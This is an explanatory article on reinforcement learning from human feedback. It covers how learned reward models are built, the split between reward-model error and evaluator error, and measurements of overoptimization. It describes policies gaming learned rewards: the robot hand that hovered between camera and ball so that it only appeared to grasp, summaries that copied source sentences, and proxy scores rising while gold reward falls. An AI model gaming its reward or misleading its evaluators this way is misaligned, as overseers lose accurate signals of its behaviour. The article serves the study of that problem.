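# When a learned reward goes wrong: misgeneralizing reward models and policies that game them

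## How a policy is trained on a learned reward

Reinforcement learning methods train a program by trial and error. The program acts, a number called the reward records how well it did, and an algorithm adjusts the program so that actions with high reward become more likely. The program's rule for choosing actions is called its policy. In a video game, the reward can be the game's score, but many tasks have no such number. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Someone would have to define a clean table as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula would often reward behaviour that leaves the table dirty.

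Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the formula with a learned function. People repeatedly pick the better of two outputs from the program. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their picks, and the policy trains on the reward model's scores. Christiano and colleagues used the method on simulated robots and Atari games, and it later became famous through language models. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits RLHF with much of ChatGPT's success and describes it as now one part of "post-training", the several rounds of training that follow a model's initial training on large amounts of text.

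The second network is needed because reinforcement learning can require hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone can pay people to watch. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, contractors took three to five seconds to compare two clips of a second or two each, and on a set of simulated robotics tasks, training on about 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the real reward. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) trained policies on 2 million scored outputs. People supplied as few as 5,000 comparisons for the simpler tasks and up to 60,000 for summarization, so they checked almost none of the scores used in training.

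### The chain from intention to policy

Let x be a piece of behaviour, such as a summary, a chat reply, or a few seconds of robot movement.

- r*(x), the true reward, is how good x is by the designers' intention, whether or not anyone can measure it.
- h(x) is the evaluator's judgment: how good x seems to the person (or system) who supplies the labels.
- r̂(x) is the reward model's score for x.
- π(x) is the probability that the policy produces x.

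The evaluator tries to judge r*, the reward model is trained to fit those judgments, and the policy is trained to score well on the reward model. Neither the reward model nor the policy is trained on r* directly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) points out that reward models are trained on human approval, which can differ from what is desirable. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the variant in which an AI judge, rather than a human, supplies the comparisons. The mathematics stays the same, but r̂ then approximates the AI judge's approximation of what people value.

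Writing h as a single function is a simplification, because evaluators disagree. When Ziegler and colleagues picked the best of four outputs themselves, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time (guessing would give 25%). They agreed with their hired labellers on 38% of comparisons for sentiment and 46% for summaries of Reddit posts. So h is best understood as the average tendency of the people who did the labelling, and individual picks vary around it.

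### From comparisons to scores

Why comparisons and not marks out of ten? Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people could not give consistent fine-grained ratings. But the policy needs a number for each output, so the method requires some rule that links numbers to picks. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r̂(A)) / [exp(r̂(A)) + exp(r̂(B))] = σ(r̂(A) − r̂(B))

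Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a wide gap gives a probability close to 0 or 1. Christiano and colleagues scored each clip of a robot's movements by adding up the predicted reward over all its steps. Language-model systems usually give the whole response one score.

Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss. For each labelled pair this is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the evaluator's actual pick:

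loss = −log σ(r̂(chosen) − r̂(rejected))

Suppose the reward model scores summary A at 2.0 and summary B at 1.0. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that an evaluator prefers A is σ(1), about 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the evaluator picks A and 1.31 if the evaluator picks B. The training algorithm adjusts the network to push the chosen summary's score up and the other's down. The push is proportional to the probability the model had given to the summary that wasn't chosen, which is 0.27 if the evaluator picks A and 0.73 if the evaluator picks B, so a less expected choice produces a larger push. If evaluators prefer A three times in four over many trials, the average loss is lowest at a score difference of ln 3, about 1.1, so the difference comes to reflect how reliably people prefer one summary to the other.

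The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, and a score of 7 has no meaning by itself. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write that pairwise data can identify only reward differences.

The loss also doesn't contain r*. It measures only agreement with the evaluators on the pairs they labelled, so a reward model can do very well by this measure and still have learned the evaluators' mistakes. Christiano and colleagues allowed for random mistakes, such as slips of attention, by assuming a 10% chance that the human answers at random, which caps the predicted probability of any pick at 95%. This doesn't correct for a mistake that evaluators make every time, because a consistent mistake looks the same as a preference in the data.

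### From scores to a policy

Once there is a reward model, the policy is trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The policy produces a batch of outputs, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A common algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits the size of each update. In the simplest arrangement, the reward model stays frozen after its first fit. In Christiano and colleagues' set-up, people kept comparing clips from the current policy while it trained, and the reward model was repeatedly refitted to their answers.

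*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that if the only objective is to maximise the average score, the best policy puts all its probability on the single top-scoring output. This would happen even with a perfect reward model, and it is undesirable because a language model should be able to produce more than one output. With an imperfect reward model, that output may also have the top score only because the score is wrong.

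The standard remedy is a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, π₀, which for a language model is usually one that has already learned to imitate good answers:

maximise (average of r̂(x) under π) − β · KL(π, π₀)

KL(π, π₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over the outputs that π produces. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows quickly when π often produces outputs that π₀ would rarely produce. The coefficient β sets how much the score must rise to justify a given amount of drift from π₀.

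Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for using a KL penalty. It preserves variety, and in their style tasks it kept the text coherent and on topic, which the labellers had not been asked to judge. It also keeps the policy from straying too far from the range where the reward model is valid, so their 2019 method already assumed that the scores were reliable only within a limited range. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, most RLHF implementations still use such a penalty.

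The objective has an exact solution:

π(x) = (1/Z) · π₀(x) · exp(r̂(x)/β)

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The derivation is short (*EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising language models, sets it out in full). At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one output to another cannot raise the objective. That requires r̂(x) − β log(π(x)/π₀(x)) to have the same value for every output. Set it equal to a constant, solve for π(x), and the formula drops out. For any β above zero the objective is strictly concave, so there is only one such policy.

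To see what β does, suppose the starting policy writes a plain summary 90% of the time and a flashy one the other 10%. The reward model scores the plain summary 0 and the flashy one 1.

| β | Share of flashy summaries at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 10 | 11% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 0.1 | 99.96% |

A large β keeps the policy close to where it started. As β approaches zero, the probability concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs among those that π₀ could produce. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, also describes this limit. An output with zero probability under π₀ stays at zero however well it scores. Ziegler and colleagues used a β of 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for Reddit posts, with scores scaled to a standard deviation of 1 on the starting model's outputs. At 0.1, if one output scores one standard deviation higher than another, the optimal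 policy multiplies its odds against the other by about 22,000.

Actual training pushes the policy toward that optimum but only approximates it. Ziegler and colleagues ran a test with a known reward function, for which they could estimate the best achievable score. A significant gap remained after 2 million outputs, though longer training mostly closed it.

### Two errors that the policy cannot tell apart

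The designers wanted a policy trained on r*, and they have one trained on r̂. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) calls the difference between the two the reward gap. Adding and subtracting h splits it in two:

r̂(x) − r*(x) = [r̂(x) − h(x)] + [h(x) − r*(x)]

The first bracket is the reward model's error about the evaluator, where the network gives x a score that the evaluator's judgment would not support. The second is evaluator error, where the judgment itself is wrong about the true reward. This split is algebraically trivial but useful, because the two errors have different causes and need different fixes.

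Ziegler and colleagues' summaries illustrate the second bracket. The researchers told their labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not tell them to penalise copying. The trained policy mostly copied whole sentences from the source text, and on Reddit posts the labellers preferred its summaries to the human-written reference summaries 96% of the time. This may be partly because copied sentences are usually accurate. But the researchers also concluded that the labellers had been judging something other than the quality the researchers wanted, perhaps because checking for copying is quick. More labels from the same people under the same instructions would only have fitted r̂ more closely to the same preference.

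Now put the split into the formula for the optimal policy:

π(x) ∝ π₀(x) · exp(r*(x)/β) · exp([r̂(x) − h(x)]/β) · exp([h(x) − r*(x)]/β)

The two errors affect the optimal policy only through their sum. Consider a worthless summary that scores two points too high. Perhaps evaluators would reject it and the reward model is wrong about them (an error of 2 + 0), or perhaps evaluators love it and the reward model predicts this correctly (0 + 2). The optimal policy is the same in both cases, and errors of +2 and −2 would cancel and have no effect on it. Examining the trained policy therefore can't show which error is responsible. Finding out requires showing the output to the evaluators and asking for their judgment. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) arrives at a similar expression by splitting the learned reward into a true component and a spurious one,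 with the policy tilted toward a weighted sum of both.

Comparisons fix scores only up to a constant, so r̂, h and r* need a common scale before they can be subtracted from one another. An error that is the same for every output is absorbed into Z and does no harm. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) classifies reward errors as harmful, benign or beneficial, according to whether they slow, don't affect or speed up the rise in true reward during training.

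### Specification gaming and goal misgeneralization

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In the standard example, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. It was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. The paper applies the term to learned rewards as well as hand-written ones, and its examples include a simulated hand that hovered between the camera and the object it was meant to grasp.

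Goal misgeneralization occurs when a policy competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations, even though the feedback in training was correct (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022, *Goal Misgeneralization*). In the usual example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a game-playing agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the right-hand end.

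The second term is easy to misapply to RLHF, because a reward model is also a trained network and can also generalize badly. But when it does, the policy receives wrong scores during its own training, whereas Shah and colleagues' definition requires correct feedback. The coin agent learned the wrong thing from a reward that was correct throughout. In the Lego case, the reward itself was wrong, and the policy did what earned it.

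A learned reward can go wrong in more places. When a bad result gets a high score, the error may have come from the evaluator or from the network trained to imitate the evaluator.

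## The robot hand that hovered in front of the ball

The simulated hand that hovered between a camera and an object has become a stock example of a learned reward going wrong. The only first-hand account is in OpenAI's blog post *Learning from human preferences* (13 June 2017), in which Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray announced the method of training on human comparisons. Most of the post describes successes, such as a simulated robot that learned to do backflips. It covers the hand in one paragraph under the heading "Challenges", an animation, and a sentence about the fix.

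A robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead put its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI offered this as an example of how the method can produce policies that "trick the evaluators". To fix this, the team added thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for evaluators to judge depth.

OpenAI did not report how many labels or training runs it used, or the success rate before or after the repair. It is also unclear why the white lines already appear in the animation of the failure. The team may have rendered the old behaviour again with the lines in place, or the hand may have kept hovering for a while after the lines were added, until new labels changed the reward model.

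### An experiment missing from the paper

The post announced the paper by Christiano and colleagues, but neither the conference version nor the later version with appendices contains a grasping experiment. In the paper's eight simulated robotics tasks, robots run, hop, swim, balance a pendulum or reach for a point. The reaching task is the closest to grasping, but the robot arm only has to bring a green dot near a red one, with no object to pick up. Christiano and colleagues also trained three behaviours that had no ready-made reward: a backflip, running on one leg, and keeping level with other cars in a driving game. An appendix reproduces the evaluators' instructions for each robotics task, and none of them concerns a hand.

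DeepMind, which collaborated on the work, had published its own announcement, *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), a day before OpenAI's. It left out the robot hand and described a failure in the video game Pong. When people stopped giving feedback early in training, the reward model had to estimate scores for situations that nobody had judged, and the policy learned to hit the ball back and forth without winning or losing a point. OpenAI's announcement attributed the hand's failure to the limits of what evaluators could see, while DeepMind's attributed the Pong failure to the reward model's estimates.

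Some later writers misattributed the experiment. In a 2020 post, Krakovna and colleagues, also at DeepMind, reproduced the animation and credited it to the 2017 paper, which doesn't contain the experiment. Casper and colleagues then credited Krakovna and colleagues with running it. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a post about evaluators who see only part of what an AI system does, correctly traces the example to OpenAI's announcement.

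Later accounts also added details. Casper and colleagues wrote that the evaluators worked from two-dimensional renderings and could not distinguish hovering from grasping. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) specifies a claw hand and a single viewing perspective. Most of these details are reasonable inferences, since OpenAI mentioned only one camera and would have had little reason to add depth cues if the evaluators could already see depth.

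*AI Finds A Way* adds a more doubtful detail, that a person looked at the screen to judge whether the robot was holding the object. In the published method, evaluators instead saw two clips and picked the better one. Someone can prefer a clip of a hovering hand because it looks closer to success than the alternative, without believing that the hand is holding anything. If the hand's evaluators also compared clips, a high score for hovering doesn't prove that anyone mistook it for a grasp.

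The language about the policy also became stronger. OpenAI wrote that training can lead to policies that trick evaluators, while Krakovna and colleagues wrote that the agent "learned to fool the human evaluator". Neither group reported evidence about what the policy represented internally, so both phrases are best read as descriptions of the outcome.

### Why a single camera is not enough

Krakovna and colleagues' caption describes a simulated hand near a yellow sphere on a platform, with a red sphere floating above. Nobody published the distances, so the figures here are illustrative. The ball is one metre from the camera, and the hand is 80 cm from the camera on the same line of sight.

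A camera records the direction of each point but not its distance. In the simplest camera model, a point at sideways offset X and distance Z appears in the picture at a position proportional to X/Z. A hand 10 cm wide at 80 cm therefore spans 10/80 = 0.125, the same as a hand 12.5 cm wide at one metre (12.5/100). The hovering hand, 80 cm from the camera, looks 25% larger than it would at the ball, one metre away, but a viewer can't tell from one image whether the hand is nearer or larger.

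An evaluator who knew the hand's proper size could notice that it looks too large, at least when the gap is 20 cm. But a hand 5 cm in front of the ball looks only about 5% larger, and at 2 cm the difference is about 2%, which is easy to miss in a short clip. The overlap in the picture doesn't help much either. A hand that really holds the ball also covers part of it, and the ball hides some of the fingers wrapped around the back, so it is hard to spot when those fingers aren't there.

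A second camera at right angles to the first would show the whole 20 cm gap. A test in which the hand had to lift the ball would also reveal the problem, since a hovering hand would leave the ball on the platform. A simpler fix is to add white lines that mark fixed places in the scene, so that evaluators can compare the hand's position with something whose distance they know.

Adding the lines shows that the team thought evaluators were misjudging depth. The repair's success is weaker evidence that the team was right. Unless the reward model itself received the camera image, the lines could improve it only through new labels. New labels on hovering clips would help if evaluators had previously judged hovering wrongly, but also if no one had judged it before and the reward model had extrapolated.

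### How the published experiments collected labels

The hand was probably trained much like the paper's other simulated robots. OpenAI presented it as a product of the same system, and Amodei and Christiano worked on both the post and the paper. But nobody has confirmed this, so the details below describe the other robots and may not apply to the hand.

In those robotics tasks, the reward model was a small network with two layers of 64 units. Its inputs were the simulator's measurements, such as positions and velocities, and the robot's actions. (For Atari games, the reward model was a larger network that received images of the screen.) The researchers trained three copies, each on a different random resample of the comparisons, and averaged their normalised outputs.

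Evaluators watched rendered clips 1.5 seconds long, so they and the reward model had different information about the same behaviour. Christiano and colleagues knew this mattered. They removed the standard tasks' penalty for large torques at the robot's joints because a human supervisor can't see torques. For the pendulum task, they warned evaluators that the pendulum would often be off the side of the screen.

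The general instruction was to choose the clip in which better things happen, with one rule: "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." Evaluators could also answer "tie" or "can't tell". A tie trained the reward model to give the two clips equal scores, but the researchers dropped every "can't tell" from the data. An evaluator who noticed that the hand's depth was ambiguous and clicked "can't tell" would therefore have done nothing to correct the score the reward model already gave to hovering.

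The timing of the labels matters as well. A quarter of the comparisons came from a randomly initialised policy at the start of training, which is 175 out of a budget of 700. A random policy would seldom grasp a ball or hold a hand steadily in front of one, so those labels would probably have had little to do with either. After that, the authors reduced the labelling rate as training went on. Relative to the initial rate, the rate after T frames of experience was

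rate(T) = 2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000)

The labelling rate falls to half its initial value after 2 million frames, a quarter after 6 million and a tenth after 18 million. The first 2 million frames therefore get as many labels as the next 4 million, or the 8 million after that. This schedule was a compromise between having a good reward model from the start and adapting it as the policy reached new situations. Human labelling followed the schedule only approximately, because contractors worked at uneven speeds. A behaviour that appeared late would have received fewer labels per frame than one that appeared early.

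#### Which clips reached the evaluators

People kept comparing clips while the policy trained, so someone could plausibly have seen the hand hovering. But they saw only a small share of any policy's behaviour, which Leike and colleagues put at around 0.1%.

The way the algorithm chose pairs of clips also affected that share. It drew ten candidate pairs for every pair it sent to an evaluator. Each of the three reward networks predicted which clip the evaluator would prefer, and the algorithm sent the pairs on which their predictions varied most. Suppose one clip shows the hand hovering and the other shows it lying idle. If the networks put the probability that an evaluator prefers hovering at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the variance is about 0.11 and the pair is likely to be sent. If they put it at 0.95, 0.94 and 0.93, the variance is below 0.0001 and the pair is unlikely to be sent. If all three networks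 were wrong in the second case, the evaluator would probably not see the pair and so could not correct them.

Christiano and colleagues called this selection rule a crude approximation and found that it made performance worse on some tasks. In the conference version, they also specified that the candidate clips came from the policy's latest behaviour. Once a policy hovered most of the time, most candidates would have shown hovering, which should have made it hard for evaluators to miss. But many pairs would have shown hovering in both clips. Comparing those clips could teach the reward model which kind of hovering people preferred, but not how hovering compares with a grasp. And if the policy had never grasped the ball, there would have been no clip of a real grasp to compare with hovering.

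### What would settle the diagnosis

The most useful missing evidence is the set of labels. OpenAI's phrase about tricking the evaluators comes from people who were there, and it implies that the evaluators saw hovering clips and judged them favourably. But this one-line summary could also describe a run in which the reward model scored hovering highly without any such label, and the researchers noticed only when they watched the finished policy. The labels would show whether evaluators compared hovering clips with others, what the other clips showed, and which they picked. It would also help to know who the evaluators were. For the backflip and the other two new behaviours in the paper, the authors gave the feedback themselves. If they also did so for the hand, the people who misjudged the depth knew exactly what the task required.

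The reward model's input matters almost as much. If it received three-dimensional positions, as in the published robotics tasks, the gap between hand and ball was there in the numbers. If it received the camera image, hovering and grasping would have looked nearly the same to the network as well. Combining the two unknowns gives six possible histories:

| | Reward model received 3D positions | Reward model received the camera image |
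|---|---|---|
| Evaluators preferred hovering clips | It fitted mistaken labels, although its input contained the gap | It fitted mistaken labels, and its input obscured the gap too |
| Nobody labelled hovering clips | It extrapolated wrongly from other behaviour | It scored hovering like the similar-looking clips it had trained on |
| Evaluators marked hovering clips down | It failed to learn a difference that its input contained | It may have had too little information to learn the difference |

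OpenAI's wording fits the top row best, but it doesn't distinguish between the two columns.

What "trick" and "fool" could mean here depends partly on the policy's input, which OpenAI did not publish. If the policy received only the hand's joint angles and the ball's position, it had no direct information about a camera or a person watching. It could still have learned by trial and error to hover in the right place, because with a fixed camera, the line from the lens to the ball is a region of space where the hand scores well. A policy that received the camera image could also have related its movements to how the scene looked.

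## Overoptimization and how it is measured

With a full record of the training that led the robot hand to hover, one could plot the reward model's average score and the true reward against the amount of training. Overoptimization is the part of such a plot where further training raises the score while the true reward stalls or falls. Some papers define it more narrowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the word only where raising the score strictly lowers the true reward.

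Both definitions leave the cause open. Most later work builds on the measurements that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They expected the fall to come mainly from the reward model's failures on unfamiliar outputs. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes the same pattern but claims that it "isn't a generalization problem" but a measurement problem. More precise curves wouldn't settle that disagreement.

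### A reward model in place of the human

The reward model's score is easy to plot, but estimating the true reward, or how much people like a policy's outputs, takes many human comparisons, and even more when the differences between policies are small. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the human with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 project to train language models to follow instructions. They treated this "gold" model's score as the true reward.

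The gold model also labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the response with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred. The researchers set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which describes the same set-up, explains that the gold model is usually much larger than the proxy because human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture, and the difference in size imitates this.

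Gao and colleagues optimized for the proxy score with two methods, reinforcement learning with PPO and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers to a prompt from the policy and keeps only the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy's weights. A larger n means more optimization.

Both methods move the distribution of outputs away from the starting policy's, so KL divergence can serve as the horizontal axis. For best-of-n it has a simple formula:

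KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains intuitively why best-of-n has a KL divergence close to log n. Sampling until an output lands in a region with probability p gives a KL divergence of −log p, and best-of-n roughly takes the top 1/n of outputs. The exact formula is log n − (n−1)/n, which with natural logarithms gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000.

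One batch of N answers is enough to estimate the result for many values of n. If the answers are ranked by proxy score from 1 (worst) to N (best), the answer at rank i has the highest proxy score in C(i − 1, n − 1) of the C(N, n) groups of n answers, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Averaging the gold scores with these shares as weights gives the expected gold reward. With four answers and n = 2, the weights from worst to best are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6.

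### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues wrote their results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence, and shifted the scores so that the starting policy's average was zero. Two formulas fitted the gold reward well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data (this β is unrelated to the coefficient of the KL penalty). Roughly, α is how fast the gold reward rises with distance, and β is how quickly that rise slows.

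Take best-of-n with the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.2. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, which reaches zero at d = α/(2β) = 2.5. The gold reward there is α²/(4β) = 1.25. (A caption in the paper labels α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

| Answers per prompt (n) | KL in nats | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
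| 147 | 4 | 2 | 1.20 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 1.20 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 5 | 0 |

The peak is broad, with the gold reward changing by only 0.05 between 147 and 22,000 answers. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion answers per prompt, so with constants like these, nobody using best-of-n would see the gold reward fall that far.

Reinforcement learning can move a policy further than best-of-n before the true objective falls. Its fitted curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, whereas the best-of-n curve returns to zero at twice its peak distance. In tasks such as summarization, OpenAI could typically reach a KL divergence of about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true objective began to fall.

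A KL divergence of 10 nats does not represent the same amount of optimization in reinforcement learning as in best-of-n. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL to achieve the same improvement, and more to overoptimize. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the proxy or gold score. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold reward. KL is therefore a good measure of optimization within one method but a poor way to compare methods.

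The formulas have no theoretical derivation. The researchers tried various forms and kept those that fitted. But the best-of-n formula, which they chose using data up to n = 1,000, then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near the start, because its slope there is infinite. Neither formula describes the proxy's own score well. That score rises roughly in proportion to d, but not closely enough for a straight line to predict it.

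The curves are also averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much messier. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers by proxy score is "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 is about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 describes a pothole and has a gold score of 0.55.

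### What moves the peak

Larger proxies did better. β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. For reinforcement learning, α hardly changed, so the improvement came almost entirely from β. Small changes in β have a large effect in that formula. With α = 1, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79.

More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same data repeatedly didn't fix this. A reward model that gives each response in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred has a cross-entropy loss of ln 2, or about 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the test loss to 0.686 and four passes brought it to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 comparisons brought it to 0.655. The researchers suspected that proxies with equal test loss would withstand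 optimization equally well, whatever their size and data, but found only weak evidence for this.

A 6-billion-parameter policy overoptimized the proxy about as much as a 1.2-billion-parameter one, although a more capable policy might be expected to find the proxy's mistakes sooner. Its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The larger policy gained less from optimization because it started from a higher level. The comparison covered only two sizes, so a trend could still appear over a wider range.

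Gao and colleagues found that policies trained with a KL penalty had higher proxy scores at a given KL distance, but no higher gold scores. The penalty made training settle at a smaller distance, much as stopping early would have. Lambert, by contrast, writes in his textbook that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance but requires more training steps. Gao and colleagues warned that their result could be particularly sensitive to training settings, and they ran all their other experiments without a penalty. Their finding is a good reason not to assume that a penalty improves gold scores at a given KL distance, but it doesn't rule out that some penalty could.

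### What later measurements changed

Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues found one using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy could reach. With M comparisons, this peak grew in line with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Log M fit slightly better when the labels were noisy, so the data for that proxy don't really distinguish it from √(log M). For the larger proxies with noiseless labels, √(log M) fit significantly better.

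Either way, the returns diminish sharply. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500 but raises √(log M) by only 40%.

Aouad and colleagues also derived the formula from a simplified model, in which each possible response has a true reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. A policy that may move at most K nats from its starting point, using M comparisons, can gain no more than

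s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. With plenty of data, the ceiling rises with √K, which matches the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves. With plenty of KL but little data, extra KL gains nothing, so the allowance for K should grow with log(pM). The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of the sampled answers that imitates the KL-penalised optimum. Nobody has yet tested the law with human labels or with actual training of a policy.

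The fall in gold reward looks less universal than it did in 2022. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) uses the economists' term "rent" for the part of the proxy gain that isn't matched by a gain in gold reward. After reinforcement learning, rent made up 41% to 66% of the final proxy gain, yet gold reward levelled off instead of collapsing. This is overoptimization in the broader sense, since the proxy score kept rising without a matching improvement, but not in Aouad and colleagues' stricter sense.

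Other reward models still fail quickly. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a proxy that learned only to predict an expert model's numerical scores was overoptimized within 200 steps of reinforcement learning in every round. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written feedback was much more robust. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes a similar deterioration at high KL in direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on preference comparisons without a separate reward model.

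### Selection on noise

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits it into several mechanisms, which predict different curves.

The simplest is regressional Goodhart, or selection on noise. If the score is the true value plus random noise, the outputs with the highest scores tend to have both high true values and large positive noise. Suppose the true value and the noise are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The score then has variance 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. If we draw n outputs and keep the one with the highest score, its score is on average about 1.41 times the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. Since the true value and the noise have the same distribution, each accounts for half of the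 winning score on average.

| n | Average score of the winner | Its average true value | Average true value if the score had no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 30 | 2.89 | 1.44 | 2.04 |
| 10,000 | 5.44 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

(The expected maxima come from University of Washington's *Expected values of normal order statistics* and, for n = 10,000, from *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*.)

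The true value rises in every row, even as the gap between score and true value widens from 0.40 to 2.72. A widening gap alone therefore doesn't show that optimization is doing harm. Choosing from 10,000 outputs by a score that is half noise still gives a much better result than choosing from 30 by a score with no noise.

Gao and colleagues prove the general version. For a normal true value and independent normal noise, the expected true value rises in a straight line with the score, and its slope is

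Var(true value) / [Var(true value) + Var(noise)]

This is always positive, so more noise flattens the line but can't turn it downward. Because their gold curves did turn downward, the researchers concluded that either the noise had some other distribution or another mechanism was involved.

A shortage of data doesn't by itself make true reward fall either. In Aouad and colleagues' model, the ceiling flattens when the comparisons run out. They use a proxy that scores each response by its average true reward given all the labels. With such a proxy, a policy's expected score always equals its expected true reward, so raising one can't lower the other, but this isn't guaranteed for real reward models.

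#### When the noise has heavy tails

Whether more optimization lowers the true reward can depend on the distribution of the noise. Suppose the score is exactly right except for a glitch that hits one output in 10,000 and adds a random amount between 1,000 and 2,000, regardless of quality. A best-of-10 sample will almost never include a glitched output, and the winner's true value averages about 1.5. A best-of-100,000 sample will almost always include some, and the winner will be the one with the largest glitch, whose true value averages about zero. The true reward now rises and then falls, even though the error is still independent of quality.

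*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that normal noise produces only a very weak version of Goodhart's law. But if the noise follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the score and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest-scoring outputs. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) extends the point to training with a KL penalty. When the error has light tails, loosening the penalty lets the optimal policy's true reward grow without limit, but when it has heavy tails, some policies earn an arbitrarily high score while being no better than the starting model. Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. Heavy-tailed noise could therefore cause a fall in true reward, but these measurements don't suggest that it explains the falls seen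 so far.

### Leaving the familiar range

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization moves into a region where the old relationship between score and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions. In one, the relationship is the same everywhere, but the measure was an approximation that worked only where people had observations. In the other, the relationship changes, as when an instrument starts to read too low because the wind exceeds its design limits.

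Answer length, an example that Gao and colleagues also use, shows how optimizing an approximate reward can lower true quality. Suppose an answer x hundred words long has true quality x − x²/4. If no training answer exceeds 50 words, the squared term is at most about 0.06, and a reward model could easily learn the simpler rule that quality equals x. At 200 words, true quality peaks at 1, while the model's score is 2. At 400 words, the score is 4 and true quality is back to zero.

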